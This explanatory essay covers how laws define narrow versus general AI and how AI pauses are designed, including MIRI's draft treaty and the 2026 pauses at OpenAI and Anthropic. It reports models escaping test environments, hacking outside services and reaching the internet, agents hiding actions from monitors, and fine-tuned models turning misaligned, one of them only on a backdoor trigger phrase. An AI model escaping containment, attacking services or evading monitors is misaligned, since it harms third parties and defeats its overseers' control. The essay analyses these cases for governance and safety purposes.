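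All three tests give the same result for a model that learns from protein sequences and predicts the proteins' shapes. Their results differ for other systems. A company might license a million medical textbooks and journal articles from publishers and train a model on them to answer doctors' questions. The model's purpose is biological and none of its text comes from the internet, but it answers in ordinary language. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, used no text but plans many moves ahead. It passes the data test and fails the other two, although few people worry about a program that can plan only chess moves. A drug-discovery system that uses the last experiment's results to choose the next one is also planning, and much of its value comes from doing so.

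A plausible reason for the data test is that internet text describes people, computers and AI itself. A model that learns to predict such text picks up knowledge it could use to deceive someone or break into a network, whereas DNA sequences contain no such knowledge. If that is the reason, the subject of the text matters more than its source, and "no human language" would be a better condition than "no internet text". It would also exclude more useful data, because biologists' databases are full of English notes about what each gene does.

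Yudkowsky wrote that he would drop the exemption immediately if it was "remotely complicating the issue". An exemption gives developers a reason to describe their projects as biology, and it gives inspectors more to check. If one missed project could kill everyone, as he believes, losing some new medicines is the lesser harm. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, and that AI could soon cure major diseases, may accept the loophole.

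### Generality in law

Most lawmakers define general-purpose AI rather than narrow AI, so a narrow system is whatever falls outside the definition. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Technology's Legal Edge notes in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that "significant generality" remains undefined.

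The European Commission's guidelines use a compute threshold instead. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. That is a hundredth of the threshold for the Act's heavier duties, and roughly what developers use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. The law firm Freshfields reports that an earlier draft set the figure at 10²² FLOP.

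Neither half of this criterion measures how many different tasks a model can do, and the criterion can exclude a larger model while including a smaller one. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives two examples. Training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the limit. Training a model with 1 billion parameters for 370,000 chip-hours takes 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above it.

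Under the Commission's guidelines, a speech-transcription model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP doesn't count as general-purpose, even though it generates text, because it does only one job. Freshfields gives image upscaling as another example, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds weather forecasting and gaming. A model below the limit can still count if it is general enough. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission expects to assess each case individually.

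Suppose the developer of the transcription model teaches it to translate what it hears, then to summarise recordings, then to answer questions about them. At some point the model performs a wide range of distinct tasks, but the criterion has no minimum number of tasks. At 10²³ FLOP this uncertainty matters little, because the developer's duties are mainly to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the same wording defined the scope of a ban, the developer would have to guess whether teaching the model to summarise was illegal.

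AlphaFold 3 doesn't meet the output condition in the Commission's criterion for general-purpose AI because it produces molecular structures rather than language, pictures or video, but the *International AI Safety Report* counts it as general-purpose.

Regulators could instead test breadth directly. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework by Burden and colleagues for judging models on four groups of abilities: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning, concepts and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Such a test is closer to what people mean by "general" than a compute total is. But it works only on a model that already exists, and someone still has to choose the score at which generality becomes significant.

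Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft bill, the *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos* Act, describes what counts as narrow instead. It would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Its definition of a chatbot excludes software that gives only "contextualized replies" and is "unable to respond on a range of topics outside of a narrow specified purpose".

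An airline could build a booking assistant on a general-purpose model and use instructions and filters to keep it on the subject of flights. The assistant is narrow as a system, but the model inside it can also write essays and computer code. Whether the assistant is "unable" to discuss other topics depends on how well the filters work, and Scher and colleagues observe that it is fairly easy to get round the safeguards on even the most advanced models. Judging the assistant as the airline offers it makes sense for a bill about harm to customers, but less sense for a limit on dangerous models, because someone who steals the model can leave out the filters.

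Many governments have not tried to define general-purpose AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no leading AI developer, including the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. It identifies 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals that bear on general-purpose AI, 58% of which do not define it. The rest contain 52 definitions, but just over two-thirds of these omit generality, the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Many instead define generative AI by the kind of content it produces, which can include narrow systems, such as one that only composes music.

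Only five of the twenty binding instruments define general-purpose AI or something like it, compared with nearly half of the others. Only the EU and South Korea use a numerical trigger or let officials designate a model. In the other fifteen jurisdictions with a definition, developers have to decide for themselves whether it covers their model.

The 58% figure is less worrying than it sounds. The twenty jurisdictions aren't a representative sample, and Schwab and colleagues included some laws because they target a particular harm, such as voice cloning. A court can apply a law against cloning someone's voice without knowing what generality is, but a law that exempts narrow AI needs some definition of generality to separate narrow systems from general ones.

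### Approved applications and approved methods

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It allows for narrow AI but does not define it. A technical body could authorise exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and any other activity its director considered safe. The United States and China could each veto an exception. An exception might allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption that officials will approve a smaller one.

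This is closer to a licence than a definition. Officials would see the training code and data before a run started, and could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if worrying abilities appeared. The draft therefore uses all three tests in Yudkowsky's exemption, at different stages. This is more thorough than relying on a definition, but takes a lot more work. On Scher and colleagues' figures, 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A hospital research group could do a run that large. It would then need American and Chinese inspectors to come to the facility and approve the run in writing, though an exception for medical technology would make their approval likely.

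The draft also includes a list of approved training methods. Above 10²² FLOP, developers could use only methods on the list, and inspectors would check their code against it. Unlike the exceptions for applications, the list is meant to help enforce the treaty's restrictions on research into better algorithms, which would let developers train more capable models within the same compute limit. An unlisted method in a developer's code would be evidence of forbidden research. The list therefore doesn't distinguish narrow models from general ones. A small chatbot trained in a standard way would use only approved methods, but a driving system with a new network design would not, at least until officials added the design.

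That seems backwards if the aim is to spare narrow AI, but methods spread from one field to another. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, in a 2017 paper that was mainly about machine translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. An exemption that left translation researchers free to invent new methods would have allowed them to develop the transformer.

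### Narrow systems that are dangerous

Exempting narrow AI from restrictions assumes that it is safe enough without them. Schwab and colleagues make a similar assumption in choosing which laws to study. They attribute two risks to advanced general-purpose systems but not to narrow ones. One is loss of control, where people can no longer correct an AI or shut it down. The other is significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

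The assumption is reasonable when the risk is loss of control. A system that reads medical images has no information about the people who could switch it off and no means of acting against them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre likewise attributes the danger to the combination of generality, autonomy and intelligence.

It is doubtful that narrow AI is safe where weapons are concerned. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment at a small pharmaceutical company. The company's software designed drug molecules and penalised toxic ones. When researchers changed it to reward toxicity, it generated 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers didn't make any of them, and making a nerve agent is hard, so the experiment is not evidence that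 the software alone would give someone a weapon. But few systems are narrower, and changing this one's purpose took very little work.

Biological models raise the same concern on a larger scale. Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The usual formula puts its training compute at 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²), or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Evo 2 would pass all three of Yudkowsky's tests, since it is for biology, did not learn from internet text and does not talk or plan. Its developers still worried about misuse, so they trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect people, other animals or plants.

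Leaving out training data is a weaker safeguard when anyone can download the model and train it further. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting the sequences of other human-infecting viruses, but it was only slightly better than chance at identifying mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. The fine-tuning therefore restored some of the missing ability without making the model a useful weapons tool.

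In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. These viruses don't infect people, and doctors may one day use similar ones against drug-resistant bacteria. Designing a virus that spreads among humans would be much harder, but a model could get better at it without being able to hold a conversation.

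Executive Order 14110 addressed this danger by setting a limit of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general limit, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The order gave extra scrutiny to the kind of model that Yudkowsky was willing to exempt. These positions are compatible, because Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that escapes human control, while the biological limit was aimed at weapons that people might make with an AI's help. A biology model can be safe in the first respect and dangerous in the second, so exempting it from a ban on superintelligence should not automatically exempt it from rules about biological weapons.

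The biological limit also had gaps. Evo 2, released after President Trump revoked the order, would have exceeded it more than twentyfold. But Evo 1, an earlier model that King and colleagues also used, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 300 billion DNA letters, which comes to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, well below the limit.

The word "primarily" left another gap. Suppose a developer trained a model of Evo 2's size on the same 9.3 trillion DNA letters plus 10 trillion tokens of English. Biological data would make up 48% of the total, so the limit would arguably rise to 10²⁶ FLOP. Training would take about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the developer would no longer have to report the model. It would be just as capable in biology and could also explain it to a beginner.

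Narrow systems can also cause harm unrelated to weapons. Sun and colleagues report that Clearview AI trained a facial-recognition system on up to three billion images, and that regulators argued this violated people's privacy rights. The EU AI Act has separate rules for uses such as biometrics and hiring. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the provider's intended purpose for a system is decisive under these rules, so a system can be high-risk no matter how narrow it is.

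### Narrow training with broad effects

Exemptions based on purpose or data also rest on the assumption that training a model for one thing will change it in only one respect. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported an exception in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

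The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time. In some answers it recommended that AI enslave humanity, and in others it gave users dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

To find the cause, the researchers also fine-tuned some models on secure code and others on the same flawed code, but with requests in which the user asked for insecure code to use in a class. Neither group behaved this way. The flaws alone were therefore not enough, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind them matters. In another version, they trained the model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. It then gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and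 almost never without it, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found they could largely reverse the effect by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples.

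All these experiments began with a general-purpose model, so they are not evidence that a protein model trained from scratch would become hostile to humans. Most answers remained normal, and a hostile answer in a chat is very different from a hostile act. The findings do count against exempting models that a company has "specialised" by fine-tuning. The company's data and purpose may both be narrow, but the underlying model is still general-purpose, and narrow training can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks.

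A compute limit wouldn't alert a regulator to such a change. Assuming the 6,000 examples averaged 500 tokens each, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁶)). That is about 1/17,000 of the amount at which MIRI's draft requires approval. The European Commission says that a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

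Some fields are also too broad for "narrow" to mean much. Coding is one, because an agent that can write and run programs can act on any computer it can reach. Finding and fixing a flaw in a company's network takes much the same skills as breaking in. A coding agent can also build tools for work it can't do itself. If it plays chess badly, it can write a program that plays well, and it can write the code to train a new model for another field.

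AI research consists largely of writing such code. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before AI can automate AI research, because they fear that progress would then become too fast to control. An exemption for coding would therefore cover one of the abilities they most want to prevent. Coding agents also need to understand ordinary language well, since people use it to describe the programs they want. A developer could hardly train a useful agent without a lot of text.

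### Four systems compared

The table applies the tests to four hypothetical systems. The protein-structure predictor learned from sequences and known structures, using 5 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. The driving system learned from camera recordings and drivers' actions, using 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The coding agent is a general language model with extra training on code, and its training used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The biology model learned from DNA and from scientific papers on the web, using 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and scientists can ask it questions in English.

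| Test | Protein predictor | Driving system | Coding agent | Biology model with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for one field | Yes | Yes | Yes, if coding is one field | Yes |
| No internet text | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| No talking or planning | Pass | Unclear, since it plans routes | Fail | Fail |
| Commission's criterion for general-purpose AI | Not met | Not met | Met | Met, but the developer could argue that it lacks generality |
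| Blackburn's exclusion for narrow chatbots | Not a chatbot | Not a chatbot | Unlikely to apply | Applies only if it can't leave the subject |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Needs approval; might get a medical exception | Needs approval; driving is a listed exception | Banned | Needs approval; might get a medical exception |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | No report | No report | No report | Report if the data is mainly DNA |

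The protein predictor counts as narrow under every test that applies to it. The coding agent counts as general under almost every test except purpose, which is the easiest test for a developer to satisfy through careful wording. Only the word "planning" keeps the driving system from counting as narrow, and lawmakers could fix that by allowing a system to plan a vehicle's movements and nothing else.

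The biology model is a harder case. Without its language interface, it would be much like Evo 2 and could pass Yudkowsky's tests. The interface would also let people who have never worked with genetic software use the model, which is helpful for a doctor but dangerous if the user wants to make a weapon. A test for generality captures only part of that danger, because the model contains the same knowledge of DNA with or without the interface.

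### Listing the clear cases

Supporters of an exemption can answer that the law doesn't need to settle every case. The disagreements in the table are mostly about the coding agent and the biology model, and neither is an obvious candidate for an exemption. Few people would hesitate to exempt weather forecasting, image upscaling or reading X-rays. Lawmakers could list such applications by name and leave everything else under the general rule. They would then have much less need to define "narrow".

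Exemptions for narrow AI have precedents. MIRI's draft names self-driving vehicles and medical technology. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the EU's AI Act already applies only in a limited way to AI safety components in motor vehicles, aircraft and trains, and leaves the requirements mainly to existing laws on those products.

A list exempts products by name, but the technology inside a product can change. Waymo's researchers, for example, have built an experimental driving model, EMMA, on top of Google's general-purpose Gemini, though most people would call a driving system narrow. If a law exempted "driving systems" with no further conditions, a company could train a very capable general model and claim the exemption because the model also drives.

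Lawmakers can reduce this risk by attaching conditions to each named exemption. They might exempt driving systems that learn only from driving data and can only control a vehicle. A company that wanted to build on a language model would have to apply separately. Because a system must meet conditions on purpose, data and ability, a developer can't qualify through a description alone. However, these conditions would also exclude more harmless systems. Some safe driving systems would fail the data condition, and new applications would have to wait for officials to add them. Under a ban, that wait could keep a useful medical product off the market for years.

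Even a generous list of exemptions would leave out chatbots and coding agents, which are among the most widely used AI products. Exempting the clear cases would therefore reduce what people lose under a strict ban, but the loss would still be substantial. MIRI's draft reduces the loss further by letting people keep using existing models, so they would mainly give up the next generation.

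## What a pause stops and when it ends

An AI pause can mean that a company suspends one type of training for two weeks, that people keep today's models while nobody builds better ones, or that a treaty stops much AI research for decades. The effect of a pause depends on which activities stop, what level of AI it applies above, who has to stop, how long it lasts, and what has to be true before work can restart (the exit condition).

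The effect of a pause depends on which activity it bans. Suppose a company has finished pre-training a new model, is about to start reinforcement learning on it, lets its engineers use an early version, and sells last year's model to the public. A ban on new pre-training runs wouldn't affect any of this. A ban on all training would stop the reinforcement learning, but the engineers could still use the early version to write code for its successor. A ban on deployment would keep the new model off the market, but the company could keep improving it in private. A ban on research would stop work on better training methods, but the company could still train with its existing ones.

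How long a pause lasts and what must happen before it ends are also separate choices. A pause can end on a fixed date, whether or not AI has become safer, or continue until someone shows that it has.

### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. They asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly.

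The proposal answers most of the five questions fairly clearly. Its signatories wanted everyone to pause training for at least six months. They also gave a condition for ending the pause, which was that labs should develop powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Nobody could know whether six months would be enough to meet that condition.

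The level was the main difficulty, because there was no agreed measure of how powerful a model is. If it meant training compute, the exact limit was unknown outside OpenAI, which had kept GPT-4's total secret. Outside estimates put it above 10²⁵ FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty describes GPT-4 as the first model past that mark. If it meant test scores, a lab couldn't know before training whether its model would beat GPT-4, and a model might do better at coding but worse at translation. The two measures can also give different results for the same model. The Cohere model that Dean Ball mentions outperformed the original GPT-4 despite being much smaller.

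No leading lab announced a pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but was building other things on top of GPT-4. OpenAI could therefore claim to be doing much of what the letter asked without having stopped anything. During the proposed six months, Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 set the US government's first reporting threshold as a number of operations instead of a comparison with a named model.

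### The company pauses of 2026

The leading developers eventually paused some of their work after accidents with their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked four unnamed services and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first suspended inference on its research computers for any run of a frontier model that could execute code or use tools with internet access. The models had done the damage while running with access to tools, so stopping only training would have left part of the danger in place. OpenAI then reviewed the suspended work item by item to decide what could safely restart.

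A two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) calls the paused training "deployment-focused", while OpenAI's phrase is "our latest models intended for deployment". Both descriptions define the pause by what the company plans to do with a model. The pause could therefore stop a training run for a product but allow an identical run for an experiment, even though the experimental model might be just as likely to escape.

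OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to collect evidence that the large run would be safe. The restrictions applied to OpenAI's research systems, so customers could keep using its products. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

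OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, an upcoming model whose tests could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the slowdown would last until the right safeguards were in place, as the company's safety framework required. Some Astra training met the new security standard in August and continued, but a significant amount of other work was on hold until engineers could move it to more secure computers.

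The next pause was broader. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped the training run and said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported. The phrase "with tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference. If it applies to all three, pre-training could continue, since a model learning to predict text doesn't use tools. Many headlines said simply that OpenAI had paused training.

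That pause has ended. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on 1 October. The word "internal" suggests that customers kept their access throughout. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after the eleven-day pause ended. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that the company now bars internet access during the training of frontier models.

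OpenAI set the condition for ending its pause and also judged whether it had met it. To decide, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting. It said the agents found no route that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a harder route exists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

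Anthropic at first said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (19 August 2026). On 31 August it disclosed that it had stopped external hacking evaluations and paused "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. (These are simulated settings, often with software tools, in which a model practises tasks.) The level of risk depended on the setting rather than the model, so the same model could continue to train on mathematics problems while the company suspended its practice at breaking into networks. Axios observes that neither company was stopping, and that the industry had settled on the milder word "pacing".

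In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced that pledge with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Under the old pledge, Anthropic could decide whether to pause by looking only at its own models and safeguards. Now the decision also depends on its rivals. If two companies with equally good models both adopted this policy, neither would have a significant lead, so neither would have to pause, however dangerous the models were. The argument for the change is that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones set the pace. That is a reasonable worry if the danger comes from whoever builds the most advanced AI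 first. The argument is much weaker if the danger is that a company's own agents will attack strangers over the internet, because a company can reduce that risk by itself, as both did in the summer.

### A treaty against superintelligence

MIRI's draft agreement is an attempt to make all five choices for the whole world. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before anyone builds superintelligence. The main limits are a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and compulsory monitoring and approval for runs from 10²² FLOP upwards. Factories could keep making AI chips for countries that joined.

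The ban's threshold is below the compute that developers have already used for models such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and they want a margin in case better methods reduce the amount needed. They use compute only as a proxy for what models can do, which they would rather limit directly.

Between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A treaty can't recall those copies, so the draft has a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate it. People could still adapt an old model to a new job, but not retrain it on a large scale. The caps apply to each training run, and the draft's rules on training don't specify whether successive runs on one model count together. A developer might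 avoid monitoring by stopping each run just short of the limit, saving the model and continuing from it in a new run.

To make the limits enforceable, the draft would require every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed, and longer in practice because real training doesn't reach full speed. Someone with a small, unmonitored cluster could therefore break the ban only very slowly.

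That protection depends on training methods staying as they are. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If so, after three years the same 16 chips could match today's two-year run in about 27 days. To keep the original protection, inspectors would have to monitor any hardware with more capacity than about 0.6 of an H100 (16 ÷ 27). After five years the threshold would be 0.07 of an H100. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary PCs. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

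Progress might also come in jumps, with too little warning to adjust the limits. Or researchers might find a way to build AI that needs far fewer chips than today's neural networks, which would make a compute cap of little use. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a similar cap and also concludes that AI would continue to improve under it through better data and algorithms.

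The draft therefore also restricts research. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. A technical body would class each restricted activity as "controlled", meaning that officials monitor it, or "prohibited". The ban on prohibited work would extend to funding, teaching and publishing it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

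Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that these boundaries are unclear. They say their definition of AI may be so broad that it covers spellcheckers, which it shouldn't, and that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their monitoring rule handles the chip problem well because it depends on a cluster's total computing capacity. The owner of a cluster above the limit has to accept monitoring if its chips could train or run AI, whatever they were sold for.

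There is no equivalent for research, where one idea can serve several purposes. Suppose a medical researcher finds a way to train an image-reading model with a tenth of the usual data. If the method also works for language models, she may have done restricted research by accident. The draft leaves such questions to the technical body and requires each country to have a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. It is also unclear whether the draft restricts work on inference. The listed restrictions concern training methods, and the definition of frontier methods leaves out prompting, but the commentary says the ban should include better algorithms for inference.

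Checking compliance would also be hard. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But tens of millions of people may have some technical knowledge of AI, and a few of them working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers could escape notice.

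The table compares the pauses whose terms are clearest.

| Pause | What stops | Above what level | For whom | How long | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training | "More powerful than GPT-4" | All labs | At least six months | Confidence that effects are positive and risks manageable |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning | Latest models "intended for deployment" | OpenAI | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Stronger security, monitoring and alignment |
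| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and inference with tools | "Most capable models" | OpenAI | 11 days | OpenAI's confidence in its new safeguards |
| MIRI's draft | Large training runs and some research | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for older models | All countries, if possible | Unlimited | Agreement between the United States and China |

### Who decides when a pause can end

OpenAI's exit conditions were fairly easy to check because they concerned flaws in its own computers. The MIRI draft is meant to last until advanced AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which is much harder to establish. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible signs of this, including a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

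In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence. The tens of thousands of people who signed it called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control.

The statement doesn't say who would judge either condition. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is clearly not a consensus that superintelligence would be safe. If the share fell to 15%, someone would have to decide whether that was low enough, and whether to count researchers whose employers would profit from ending the ban. Public support would also be hard to judge. A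 ban on superintelligence would affect everyone, but Finke notes that polls on limiting AI exist for the United States and Britain and are sparse in most countries. The two conditions can also conflict if scientists become convinced before the public does.

Vague conditions are less of a problem in a public statement than in a treaty, because a statement only has to show what its signatories want. To act on the statement, a government would need to name a body and a procedure for deciding whether the conditions had been met.

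Finke examined eight existing agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that specifies when it has achieved its purpose and ends. Most only set out how a country can leave. Negotiators of an AI treaty would therefore have little to copy. He judges possible conditions for ending a treaty by how well they track the real risk, how easy they are to verify, how much freedom they leave each country and whether they have a precedent. The table gives his grades on the first two criteria and the main weakness he sees in each condition.

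| Condition for raising the limit | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers prepare to speed up when it arrives |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone causes incidents to keep the limit in place |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | A country whose membership is required refuses to join |
| Progress in safety research and social preparation | High | Medium | Governments and experts disagree about how much is enough |

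The condition most closely tied to the risk is harder to verify than the other three. Finke considers giving the decision to a council of experts, who might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But governments that care more about unemployment than the council does, or would accept more risk, may be unwilling to let it decide.

A more specific test would leave less room for disagreement, but developers would work hard to pass it whether or not their systems became safe, another case of Goodhart's law. Finke's paper gives an example of a misleading test. Testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first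 test would have relaxed its limit too early.

Finke recommends postponing the question. Countries would impose the limit for five years and set up an organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The countries would then have to agree to them. If they couldn't, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. The model is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, but its members committed to research before agreeing on restrictions, and here the restrictions would come first.

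The outcome if nobody agrees matters as much as the conditions for ending a pause. Under Finke's plan the limit would lapse, possibly with none of the dangers solved. MIRI's draft has no end date, and raising its limits permanently would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the ban in force after everyone else thought the danger had passed. People who think premature superintelligence would be fatal will prefer to risk a ban that lasts too long, while people who expect large benefits from AI will prefer to risk a limit that ends too soon.

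### Lost benefits, permanence and rivals

The most obvious objection to a long pause is that people would lose benefits that better AI could bring, including new treatments for disease. Scher and colleagues accept this loss but answer that existing models and specialised research would continue. They also argue that even a 10% chance of extinction, which they say many experts consider about right, is far more than governments tolerate from other technologies.

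How strong this answer is depends on how much a pause would reduce the danger. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without a pause, q the chance with one, and d the share of AI's future benefits that the delay costs. If a catastrophe would leave nothing of value, a pause is worthwhile on average when

(1 − q) × (1 − d) > 1 − p

If p is 10% and a pause halves it, the pause is worthwhile as long as the delay reduces the benefits by less than about 5%. If a pause only lowers p to 9%, the delay has to reduce them by less than about 1%. Twenty years of delay may take away only a small share of the benefits humanity would get over many centuries, but someone who is already ill could miss all of them.

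A pause might not help much, because advanced AI might be needed to solve alignment. In that case, a short pause followed by careful automated research could work better than a long one. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems might not solve alignment quickly, and that systems capable of solving it might already be dangerous. They concede that a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but think it might not be enough.

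Some people who would accept a five-year pause worry that it would become permanent. Chip monitoring, inspections and the tracking of researchers would last as long as the treaty, and governments could abuse them. MIRI's draft provides for a review every three years, but a review wouldn't automatically end the treaty. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more likely than the treaty to lead to authoritarian rule, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. Their argument is good if superintelligence is close, but surveillance is the more immediate danger if superintelligence is many decades away.

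A pause can also fail if rivals ignore it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. Their draft would therefore pressure countries that stayed out, starting with bans on selling them AI chips and ending, in extreme cases, with cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities building superintelligence.

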